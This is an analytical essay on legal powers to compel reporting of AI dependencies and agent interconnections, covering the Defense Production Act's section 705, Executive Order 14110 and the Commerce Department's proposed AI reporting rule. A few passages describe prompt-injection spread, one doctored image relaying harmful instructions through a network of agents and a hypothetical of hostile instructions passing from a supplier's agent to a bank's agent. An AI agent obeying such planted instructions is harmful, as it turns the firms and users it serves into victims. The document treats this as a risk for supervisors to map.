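# Legal authority to compel reporting of AI dependencies and interconnections

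## What a regulator would ask for, and what makes a reporting power

Compelled reporting of AI dependencies and interconnections means legally requiring companies to tell a public authority which AI systems, models, tools and computing services rely on one another, and which exchange instructions, data or money. As of December 2026, the powers that could require this in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom come from separate areas of law, including defence production, AI regulation, financial supervision and consumer protection. Legislators wrote most of these powers for other purposes, so what a regulator can obtain depends on the exact terms of each.

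An agent is an AI system that acts over several steps, such as calling software tools, making payments or messaging other agents. Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection and customer service, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Major banks are building them into payment workflows, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026).

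An agent rarely comes from one company. The firm that sells it may use another firm's model, which may run on a third firm's computers. Each of these is a dependency, meaning that one system or firm relies on another's model, tool, data or computing service to function. An interconnection is a channel through which two separately operated AI systems exchange instructions, data or transactions. Both systems might keep working if the channel closed, but while it is open each can pass its errors to the other. A "link" is one dependency or one interconnection between two identified parties or systems.

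### Why supervisors want a map of the links

Because few companies can afford to train a leading model, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models. Firms would then be using agents that look unrelated but share flaws, security holes and biases, and that could fail at the same time.

British figures support this too. The UK's financial supervisors, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, surveyed firms about their use of AI in 2022 and 2024. Outside suppliers implemented 17% of AI uses in 2022 and 33% in 2024. The top three model providers made up 18% of the providers that firms named in 2022 and 44% in 2024, and the top three cloud companies had about three-quarters of cloud usage. These figures appear in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities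 in the Financial Sector* (2025) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities but cannot bind them. Firms rated only about 16% of the third-party uses as highly material, so in 2024 most of this reliance was still outside their most important business.

Market data already show signs of a shared dependency. A 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, cited by the FSB, found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This falls well short of a crisis, and the FSB sees little empirical evidence so far that AI makes markets move together in ways that affect outcomes.

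Failures can also travel from one system to the next. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how well it could answer factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Spread evenly, that is a loss of roughly 6% per rewrite, small enough that a check on any single rewrite might miss it. GPT-3.5 is weak by 2026 standards, and a current model would probably lose less each time, but small losses still compound along a chain.

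Attackers can use the same channels. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and others in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents during their routine exchanges. The number of steps grew with the logarithm of the network's size, so each tenfold increase in size added only a fixed number of steps. A model developer could also do damage by accident, with an update that connects or disconnects a vast number of downstream agents.

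Tests of single systems do not reveal these problems, because every agent in a network may work as its maker intended while the network as a whole causes harm. A supervisor who looked only at the biggest suppliers could also miss the links that matter most. Hammond and colleagues note that in power grids, the lines most likely to bring down the network are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded.

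Regulators may have little time to map AI dependencies once something has gone wrong. The FSB warned in its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that risks from agents' autonomy "can materialise at great speed" and that an agent's actions may be difficult or impossible to undo. In August, the *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), from Andrew Bailey, cautioned ministers about the most advanced models. Bailey told financial firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption across many firms or "shared technology dependencies", as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

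### What supervisors cannot now see

In early 2025 the FSB surveyed its members on how they monitor AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collect some data on the use of AI, usually by sending questionnaires to financial firms. Fewer than half collect the data every year, and none does so more often. Most of these exercises are voluntary, which creates selection bias, since the firms that answer may differ from those that do not.

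The questionnaires generally go to financial firms, not to the companies that supply the AI. Authorities told the FSB that they struggle to monitor suppliers outside the scope of financial regulation. Suppliers further down the chain are even harder to monitor, because a bank may know its software supplier well but know little about that supplier's own suppliers, which the FSB calls "nth parties". It is also hard to judge how much a service matters, and the authorities that try tend to rely on each firm's own assessment.

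Even the count of dependencies is unreliable. Some firms that modify an outside model record it as a third-party model, while others record it as internally developed, which leaves the dependency out of the data. A list of contracts would also miss some dependencies, because pre-trained models often come without a formal contract between developer and user.

Interconnections are even harder to observe. The FSB states that no direct measure of interactions between AI models currently exists, and it suggests proxies such as the number of firms using each widely used model. That count would include two banks that use the same model, but it would not detect two agents on different models that trade with each other all day.

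This evidence comes only from finance and is nearly two years old, and most of the authorities planned to collect more. Those the FSB interviewed also preferred to keep rules that apply to all technologies alike, and to rely on existing frameworks unless AI-specific ones became necessary. That is reasonable if regulators can use the existing frameworks to get the missing data, which depends on the frameworks' legal terms. The broader worry remains, and in August 2026 Bailey warned that G20 countries lack systems to manage the deployment of advanced models, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026).

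The FSB's recent proposals do not close the gap by themselves. Its June consultation listed 12 practices on topics such as governance, cyber risk and third-party risk (TechInformed, *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) describes them as non-binding. In October the board called on firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval (Reuters, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, 2026), but a bank could follow that advice fully and its supervisor would still not know whose model the agent runs on.

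### What a useful request would contain

The FSB suggests several indicators that nearly specify what a regulator would ask for. They include registers of critical AI services and their providers, the number of critical services that depend on one provider or on closely connected ones, and the time and cost of switching providers. Hammond and colleagues add ways to record the network itself. One is the "ecosystem graph", which Bommasani and others proposed for documenting datasets, models and uses, along with the technical and business dependencies among them. Another is an identifier for each agent, so that an observer can tell which agents are dealing with each other.

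Together, these ideas suggest a short record for every link. It would list the parties or systems at each end, what they exchange, and which model, tool, data or computing service one takes from the other. It would also show how badly a failure would hurt the firm that relies on the link, what could replace it and how quickly. For an interconnection, the regulator would also want to know how often the two agents deal with each other and whether either can commit its owner to a payment.

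Companies might supply some of this information without a legal order, since they have their own reasons to know what they rely on. They have less reason to share it, because each firm bears the burden of disclosure while much of the benefit goes to others in the network. Hammond and colleagues point out that commercial sensitivity can stop developers from coordinating even on safety tests, and that private firms could provide too few tools for incident reporting and monitoring.

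### Seven questions for any reporting power

A reporting power is a legal authority to make someone hand over information, either as a standing duty or on demand. Seven questions help assess how useful a given power is for mapping AI dependencies and interconnections.

1. Who may demand the information? Legislatures give powers to particular authorities. A bank supervisor cannot simply use one that belongs to a trade ministry, though the law may let the two share what they collect.
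2. From whom? The addressee is the person or firm on whom the power falls. If only banks are addressees, the regulator learns about a model developer through whatever the banks know.
3. What information? A list of suppliers reveals dependencies. It reveals nothing about the messages that two agents exchange.
4. For what purpose? An authority must use its power for the ends that the statute sets, and a company can contest a demand that strays beyond them.
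5. How often? Firms can change a model or a tool overnight, so a yearly return may describe a network that no longer exists.
6. With what penalty? Where refusal costs little, a company with something to protect may prefer to refuse.
7. Until when? Some statutes contain a sunset clause, which ends their powers on a set date unless the legislature renews them.

The difference between a standing duty and a power to ask affects nearly all of these. Under a standing duty, everyone it covers reports at fixed times or after certain events, whether or not anyone asks. Because the answers come in a common form, the regulator can add them up and notice that forty banks depend on one supplier. But the form covers only what its drafters thought to include. A power to ask lets an official put a new question to a chosen company and follow up on the answer, but the official must already suspect that there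 is something to find and know whom to approach. A regulator that doesn't yet know who depends on whom would get more from a standing duty. A power to ask is better suited to examining one link closely after it has been identified.

Some laws require companies to give information to each other but not to the state. For instance, a legislature might require a model developer to give technical documents to the firms that build on its model. Regulators do not routinely receive those documents, so the duty does not give them a map of AI dependencies. But it does put the facts in writing and make clear which companies hold them, so an authority with a separate power to request information can demand the documents.

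### An example network of six links

We can compare the laws by applying them to the same small hypothetical network. A European bank at the centre has an AI agent that handles payments. An ordinary company at the edge sells office equipment to the bank and has its own agent.

| Link | Between | Kind | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank and software firm | Dependency | The bank runs a payments agent that the software firm built. |
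| 2 | Software firm and US laboratory | Dependency | The agent uses the laboratory's model to decide what to do. |
| 3 | US laboratory and cloud provider | Dependency | The model runs on the cloud provider's computers. |
| 4 | Payments agent and tool server | Dependency | The agent calls a server that an outside company operates, for example to look up an exchange rate. |
| 5 | Payments agent and equipment supplier's agent | Interconnection | The two agents negotiate, for example over a discount for early payment. |
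| 6 | Equipment supplier's agent and open-weight model | Dependency | The supplier's agent runs on a model that the supplier hosts itself. |

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its learned parameters, so others can download it and run it on their own machines. The equipment supplier in link 6 runs a model this way. It pays no AI company to run the model, and the developer may not know that the supplier uses it.

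If the cloud provider has an outage, the laboratory's model stops. So do the payments agent and every other bank's agent that needs the same model from the same data centre, whichever software firm sold the agent. If the tool server returns a wrong exchange rate, the payments agent could build an offer on it that the supplier's agent accepts, and the bank would lose money even though every system was running. Someone could also plant hostile instructions in the supplier's agent that reach the bank during a negotiation.

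No single company in the network can describe all six links from its own records. The bank has a contract with the software firm and may know little about the model beyond what the firm tells it. The software firm knows which laboratory it pays, and the laboratory knows its cloud provider. If the agent picks its tools as it works, the tool server may appear only in the agent's logs. The bank and the equipment supplier can both record the messages between their agents, but neither necessarily knows which model the other's agent runs on. Only the supplier can be expected to know about link 6. A regulator would have to collect this information from several companies in at least two countries, and existing law reaches those closest to the bank far more easily than it reaches the equipment supplier.

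## The Defense Production Act's information power and its use for AI in 2023

The Defense Production Act authorizes the federal government to obtain information from almost any company in the country. Congress passed it in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Later administrations have used it for purposes as varied as missile production and deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In October 2023, President Biden relied on the Act to make developers of the largest AI models report to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the Act remains in force until 11 December 2026.

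Three of the Act's original seven titles remain in force. Under Title I the President can make companies accept certain contracts and fill them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and other financial help to expand supply. Title VII contains the general provisions, including the information power in section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555).

### What section 705 allows

Subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". This covers both a standing duty to report, set by regulation, and individual requests made by subpoena or letter. The President may also inspect companies' books and premises, take sworn testimony, and require companies to keep records. The record-keeping power could matter a good deal for AI agents, because a company may not keep a log of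 the tools its agent calls, and the government could require it to start keeping one.

The power applies to "any person". In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act, that term includes individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, and state and local governments. A company need not hold a defence contract or belong to a regulated industry to be covered.

The main limit on this power is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act, though the President has discretion to judge whether it is. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power extends to industry studies, which assess whether American industry can support the national defence. The government can therefore gather information for a study without first having a contract, a loan or a production order to administer.

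Before the government sends any questions, a competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must have assurance that "no adequate and authoritative data are available" from a federal or other responsible agency. The second condition looks easy to meet for AI dependencies at present, given the gaps in official data that the FSB found. It would become harder if a bank supervisor built a good register, because Commerce would then have to use that register before asking banks the same questions.

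If a company defies a subpoena, the President can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime under subsection (c), with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised that fine in 1992, from $1,000. It is too small to deter a leading AI laboratory, so any deterrence must come mainly from the threat of contempt or prison. To protect the people questioned, the section usually lets them supply certified copies instead of original records, and it allows anyone under subpoena to bring a lawyer.

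If the company asks for confidentiality or the President considers it appropriate, subsection (d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing the answers unless the President determines that secrecy would harm the national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to answer.

The rule leaves some doubt about whether one federal agency may pass answers to another, because the current text does not address this expressly. From 1953 until 1992, a separate paragraph barred the disclosure of confidential price-control data even to most other federal agencies, but Congress has since repealed it. A bank supervisor who wanted Commerce's findings on AI suppliers would first need to establish whether Commerce could share them.

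### How Commerce turns the power into mandatory surveys

Presidents have delegated much of this work to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls. BIS does this through surveys under its own regulation, 15 CFR part 702. In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organisations, as Newsroom America reported. They want to know what limits additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) across the defence industry, including the cost and time of getting printed parts approved.

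The regulation, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Industrial Base Surveys*, makes it hard for a company to avoid answering. BIS sends a letter that explains the survey and sets a deadline. The company must answer completely, and BIS treats giving totals where it asked for specifics as non-compliance. Asking for more time does not suspend the deadline, and extensions generally last no more than two weeks. If the company still fails to answer, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can then go to court.

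The duty to answer overrides private contracts, so a company cannot withhold information by citing a confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier. This would help a great deal with AI, where a software firm's contract might forbid it to reveal which laboratory's model it uses.

BIS may exempt some recipients, for example those that have no physical presence in the United States, have no connection with the technology under study, or have been in business for less than a year. The last ground could be a problem for a survey of AI agents, since some of the firms that build them may be only months old, but BIS does not have to exempt them.

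BIS surveys routinely ask about dependencies. A typical survey has a section on suppliers and customers, as well as sections on finances, research and equipment. BIS defines a supplier as any organisation that provides inputs, including services, even if it is another facility of the same parent company. It calls a supplier with no alternative anywhere a "sole source". A survey using these definitions could record much of what a regulator would want to know about a dependency.

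These surveys take time because BIS must first check for existing data and get clearance from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Each answer describes the company at one moment. BIS treats every answer as confidential, whether or not the company asks, so outsiders might eventually see a study of the industry but would not normally see a map that names the companies.

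### What Executive Order 14110 required

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. Section 4.2 cited the Defense Production Act and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023).

The first group was companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Developers had to report continuously on three subjects:

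- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and who possessed the model's weights (the learned parameters), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes federal technical standards. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any testing they had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication, and the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events. The last item was the closest the order came to covering AI agents, but it concerned what a model could do with tools, so a developer could answer it fully without naming any tool its customers had connected.

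The second group was any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

Commerce was to set the technical thresholds, and the order supplied interim ones. A model counted if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for AI training. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to reach the general threshold for a model.

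The government would have learned little from these reports about who depended on whom. In the example network, the US laboratory might have reported its model and the cloud provider its cluster, but neither had to report that the model ran on that cluster. The answer to the question about who possessed the weights might have revealed the connection if the cloud provider held them. The order did not require developers to list the software firms that built on their models, and a bank that only used an agent had nothing to report.

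Another part of section 4.2 came closer to recording dependencies. It told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to provide the same details about their own customers. Each report would have named a provider and a customer that depended on it. But Biden based this part on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for dealing with foreign threats, and not on section 705. The rule would also have covered only training, so providers would not have had to report a foreign bank that ran a finished model on an American cloud.

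Commerce began collecting information in early 2024. The White House announced on 29 January that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report, especially on safety tests. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran this first collection as a pilot survey, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule to require regular reporting. BIS keeps survey answers confidential, so the public knows much more about the questions in the order than about the companies' answers.

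Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. That removed the instruction to collect reports on AI but did not change section 705 or the BIS survey regulation. A later president could give a similar instruction. BIS could also survey AI companies under its existing regulation without a new executive order, if it could justify the study.

### The separate power to command production

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. The threat concerned Title I, under which the government can direct what work a company must accept and prioritize. Section 705 instead requires a company to answer questions, and the company can keep selling the same product to the same customers.

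The two powers also have different legal tests. Title I lets the government require priority for a contract when that is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. An information request has to serve the administration of the Act or an industry study. So someone could believe that Title I gives the Pentagon no right to change the terms on which a laboratory offers its model, but still accept that BIS can ask that laboratory who its customers are.

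### The dispute over scope

Critics of the 2023 order relied on the purpose clause in section 705 to argue that routine reporting on commercial AI is not part of administering a defence production statute. If the government has neither placed a priority order with a developer nor lent it money, it is hard to identify anything under the Act that the developer's reports help to administer. Some of the required information also had little to do with production. For example, whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon bears on the harm the product might do, but not on whether American industry can supply enough of it.

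The order seems to have been written with this in mind. Its stated purpose is to ensure and verify the "continuous availability" of safe, reliable and effective AI, which frames the reports as a matter of supply. That purpose fits some of the reports better than others. Theft of model weights or a shortage of computing power could plausibly threaten the supply of AI to the armed forces, so questions about security and computing clusters belong in a study of industrial capacity. The test results fit only if an unsafe model counts as unavailable, which is a strained reading of "availability".

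Defenders have good support in two amendments that Congress made in the same 2003 law. One added the sentence on industry studies, and the other added "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" to the definition of "national defense". Critical infrastructure covers physical and "cyber-based" systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including national economic security. Together, the amendments support a study of whether American industry can keep vital computer systems running. Congress broadened the Act again in 2009, when it removed the word "defense" from the defined term "domestic defense industrial base" and let the President designate any technology as critical if it is essential to the national defense.

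Critics can answer from the same history that Congress has tended to widen the definition of national defence one subject at a time, adding space in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003, and has never added AI. They can also argue that the U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy*, which states the Act's purposes, refers to protecting critical infrastructure operations "under emergency conditions", and that a permanent duty to report on ordinary commercial products goes well beyond an emergency. Defenders can reply that the definition of national defence contains no such condition, and that to prepare for an emergency, a government has to learn beforehand what industry can do.

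In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) makes the broader objection that administrations of both parties have already stretched the Act too far, using an ever-expanding idea of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. Grabow is concerned with subsidies, which distort markets far more than a questionnaire does. But the objection also matters for AI reporting, because if everything important to the economy counts as national defence, the purpose clause no longer limits how the Act is used.

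No court ruled on the matter before Trump revoked the order. The defenders have the better case for a survey with a defined subject and an end, because Congress expressly authorised industry studies and BIS has long conducted them. The critics' case is stronger against a permanent reporting system, particularly one concerned with safety. The words "by regulation" and "require such reports" show that Congress expected some continuing duties, but each duty needs a purpose under the Act. A permanent system is also hard to call a "study". Companies could also raise constitutional objections, which would apply to any law that compels them to report.

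### Could the text support a survey of agent dependencies?

BIS could probably defend such a survey if it chose the subject carefully. For example, it could ask whether defence suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure could keep working if a major model provider failed. That question concerns industrial capacity, and a reliable answer would require the names of the models, tools and computing services that these organisations' agents use. A survey of every agent in the economy would be much harder to justify, because it would extend beyond systems that may meet the definition of critical infrastructure, such as a national payment system, to agents that do not, such as one that negotiates the price of office chairs.

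The industry studies clause in section 705 refers to the "United States industrial base", which the Act does not define. The Act does define a similar term, "domestic industrial base", in terms of "domestic sources", which are businesses that do substantially all of the relevant work in the United States or Canada under a federal contract for critical components or technology. Most commercial AI would fall outside the clause if it covered only those businesses. Whatever the subject of a study, BIS may question "any person", so it could ask an AI company with no federal contract about the services it sells to companies that have one.

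In the example network, BIS would start at the opposite end from a bank supervisor. It could ask the US laboratory which firms build on its model and which cloud provider it uses, which would reveal links 2 and 3. It could then ask the cloud provider matching questions and compare the answers. The two companies probably have thousands of other customers between them, so a few letters could show how much of the economy relies on each.

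The survey might not reach the bank, because the Act applies to the United States and its territories, according to the U.S. Code's *Territorial application of chapter*, and BIS may excuse a company with no American presence. A European bank with a New York branch might have to answer, at least about its American business. BIS could survey the software firm and the company that runs the tool server only if they too had some presence in the country. If the equipment supplier trades only in Europe, BIS would learn nothing from it about link 5, the negotiation between the two agents, or link 6, the open-weight model.

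Section 705 covers an American equipment supplier as fully as it covers a bank, which makes this power unusually useful for reaching the outer edge of a network. But BIS would still have to know that the supplier existed. It sends surveys to organisations that the government has already identified, and no one keeps a list of companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. A regulation could get around this by requiring every company with a certain kind of agent to identify itself, but critics of the 2023 order thought the Act could not support that sort of standing duty.

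Interconnections would be harder to survey than dependencies. A company can list its suppliers from its accounts, but it would need logs to describe the agents that its own agent deals with. BIS could ask for summaries, or the government could use the record-keeping power to make companies save the necessary data before a second survey. Even then, the results would soon be out of date.

Finally, section 705 does not authorize the government to fix problems it discovers through a survey. If the answers showed that forty defence suppliers relied on one model, BIS could write a study and recommend a policy, but officials would need separate legal authority to make those suppliers arrange a backup.

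### When the power expires

The sunset clause in Section 717 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4564) ends Titles I, III and VII on a set date, except for four sections. The exceptions, listed in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, include the rules on voluntary agreements with industry and the review of foreign investments. Section 705 is not exempt, so it ends on that date with the rest of Title VII.

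Congress has renewed provisions of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, at first for a year or two at a time and later for five or six. Since 2025 it has passed only short extensions.

| Law | Enacted | Expiry date it set |
|---|---|---|
| National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019 | August 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
| Public Law 119-37, a government funding law | November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
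| National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The Act lapsed in October 2025 and Congress revived it the following month. The latest extension, section 2004 of the September 2026 stopgap law (H.R. 6500), moves the expiry date in section 717(a) from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed that text by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House accepted it by 370 to 48 on 1 September and the President signed it the next day.

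Congress had not passed another stopgap by 30 November, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The White House has reportedly suggested funding the government until 31 March, while some Democrats prefer a date in February. Extending the funding would not by itself extend the Defense Production Act. The September law extended the Act in a separate provision, in a different division from the funding, and Congress would have to write a new provision to extend it again. Congress could also extend the Act through the annual defence authorisation act, as it did in 2018 and 2025.

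If Congress does nothing, it is unclear whether the information power ends on 11 December. Section 705 gives the President the power "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", which would mean until 11 December 2028, but section 705 and the Act's termination section do not refer to each other.

The argument for an immediate end to section 705 rests on its absence from the list of provisions that never expire. In 2003 Congress amended section 705 and, in the same law, added another section to that list but not section 705. The editors of the U.S. Code also include a note under section 705 that refers readers to the sunset clause for the section's termination.

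But that reading would give the two-year phrase no effect, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute meaningless. It also makes sense that the list omits section 705, because the listed exceptions are permanent and section 705 would survive only for a limited time. A bolder argument is that the Act stays "in effect" for as long as its permanent sections do, in which case the two years have not started. This would turn a temporary power into a permanent one, which Congress seems unlikely to have intended.

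The two-year reading is the more natural one, but it may not help with AI. After the other powers expire, the government can ask for information only if it needs it to administer the Act. Closing old contracts and running the permanent sections could justify some questions, but a new study of AI agents would be difficult to connect with either. BIS might still try, but a company could dispute both the two-year reading and the claim that BIS needed the information to administer the Act.

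The lapse may not protect a company that has already received a survey, because under section 706 the end of a power does not block a prosecution or lawsuit over an earlier violation. If the company wilfully ignored a survey due on 4 December, the government could still bring a case in January. If the survey was due on 18 December, the outcome would depend on the two-year phrase.

Congress might also renew the Act retroactively after a lapse. It backdated the August 1991 renewal to October 1990 and the October 1992 renewal to March 1992. A backdated renewal could formally restore the government's authority during the lapse, but the Constitution would not let Congress retroactively make a company's failure to report during that time a crime.

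### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would solve the immediate problem by moving the sunset to 30 September 2031. Representative Warren Davidson introduced it with two other Republicans and two Democrats (U.S. House of Representatives, *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April. By mid-August no one had introduced a matching Senate bill, and H.R. 7688 will die if it is not law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

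The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service, and would raise the fine for leaking confidential answers by the same amount. The increase might deter a small company, but a large AI developer could still easily pay the fine.

It would also bar the President from using information collected under the power to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning data whose loss or disclosure could cause someone substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. A list of suppliers and models would contain little of that, but agent logs could contain much more, since a payments agent may handle names, account numbers and private messages. Depending on how officials interpret this restriction, BIS might have to ask for summaries of what passes between two agents, or have companies remove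 personal details first.

The bill would leave the dispute over AI reporting unresolved. It would add public health emergencies, but not AI, to the definition of national defence. It would also create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect activities essential to the national defence, which would help defenders of an AI survey argue that AI belongs under the Act. The bill would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, but the Congressional Research Service describes no similar restriction on the information power. If the bill passed in this form, a president could find it harder to order an AI company to supply the government, but no harder to make it answer a survey.

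## The Commerce Department's proposed AI reporting rule and what replaced it

BIS's first survey of AI developers, sent on 26 January 2024, covered a single point in time. To keep the information current, BIS proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter, published in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 (89 FR 73612). The rule would have added a section on AI, 15 CFR 702.7, to the bureau's survey regulation. It never took effect, and the Trump administration has since relied on voluntary arrangements with the largest AI companies.

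### Who would have had to report

The duty would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", a term that included US citizens and permanent residents, anyone else located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, along with their foreign branches. That definition is narrower than section 705, which covers "any person". A foreign laboratory would have had nothing to report unless it worked through an American subsidiary. The New York branch of a European bank would probably not have been covered either, since a branch is legally part of the foreign company.

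A covered person had to notify BIS if it was doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- training any AI model in a run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for AI training.

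The proposal would have raised the network speed threshold from the 100 gigabits per second set in Biden's order, exempting some slower clusters from reporting. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower reporting threshold.

The proposal did not settle whether operations from separate stages of training should be added together under the first trigger. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", including both initial training and later fine-tuning. If a laboratory uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on initial training and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> on fine-tuning, only the combined total crosses the threshold.

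BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of full-time work for one person, which is a light burden for a company that can afford such a training run. The proposal added no new penalties, so a company that refused to report would have faced the Act's existing ones.

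### From first notice to final answers

The first notice could be a short email. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have to answer by fixed deadlines. Suppose the US laboratory in the example network plans to begin a training run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 1 September.

| Step | Time limit | The laboratory's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of activities planned for the next six months | 15 January, April, July and October | Reports the run by 15 April |
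| Answers to BIS's questions | 30 days | BIS asks on 1 May, answers due 31 May |
| Corrections, if the answers are incomplete | 14 days | BIS objects on 10 June, corrections due 24 June |
| Answers to requests for clarification | 7 days, though a company may ask for more | BIS asks on 1 July, answers due 8 July |
| Confirmation that there is nothing more to report | Each of the next seven quarters | Begins once the laboratory has no qualifying activity |

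In this example, BIS has its answers almost eight weeks before training starts. It could not have used them to stop the run, because the proposal required reporting but not approval. BIS also set no deadline for sending its questions, so a delay in sending them could have used up much of that time.

The laboratory rents a cluster that can theoretically perform 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. If the cluster achieves 40% of that, training takes about 43 days. The cloud provider would have had to report the cluster separately when acquiring it. As under Biden's order, neither company would have had to name the other in its report.

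### A million agents and no report

Suppose an American software firm runs a million agents on the laboratory's finished model. Each agent processes five million tokens (fragments of words) a day, and the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At the common approximation of two operations per parameter per token, the agents together use 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day. After 100 days their total equals the training threshold, but the firm does not have to report to BIS because it is only running the model.

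Owning the computers might not change this. The fleet needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second on average, roughly an eighth of the reporting threshold, so the firm could buy a cluster with plenty of spare capacity and not have to report it. If it bought one above the threshold, it would have to report the machines but not the agents, even if every agent could spend money.

Reporting under the rule thus depended on training and hardware, not on how many people or companies used a model or what systems were connected to it. An unreleased model could have required quarterly reports, while a smaller model inside the payment software of a thousand banks would have required none.

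### Whether BIS could have asked about agents

The follow-up questions might have filled some of this gap. They had to cover the topics listed in Biden's order, but BIS said they "may not be limited to" those topics. One listed topic was already broad, covering any other information on the safety and reliability of these models, and any activities or risks that concerned national security.

On a generous reading of the proposed rule, BIS could have asked a laboratory which customers run agents on its model, what tools those agents can call, and which agents can make payments. An agent's access to outside systems affects how much damage an unreliable model can do. BIS also planned to use its existing clearance for industry surveys, most of which include questions about supply chains.

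A laboratory could have answered that the listed topics all concern the developer and its model, and that nobody reading the proposal would have expected to hand over a customer list. The estimate of 5,000 hours supports this argument, because a company with hundreds of thousands of customers could hardly describe all their integrations in its share of 333 hours a year. As with an ordinary survey, BIS would have had a stronger case if it had asked only about defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

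Even willing laboratories could have reported only some of the links. In the example network, the laboratory could have reported its ties to the software firm and the cloud provider (links 2 and 3). It might also have detected the tool server (link 4) from the requests that pass through its model, if its contracts allowed it to inspect them, but probably not the equipment supplier's model (link 6). BIS would have sent these questions only to companies that had filed a notice, so the software firm with a million agents would not have received them. BIS could have sent that firm an ordinary survey, but section 705 already allowed this.

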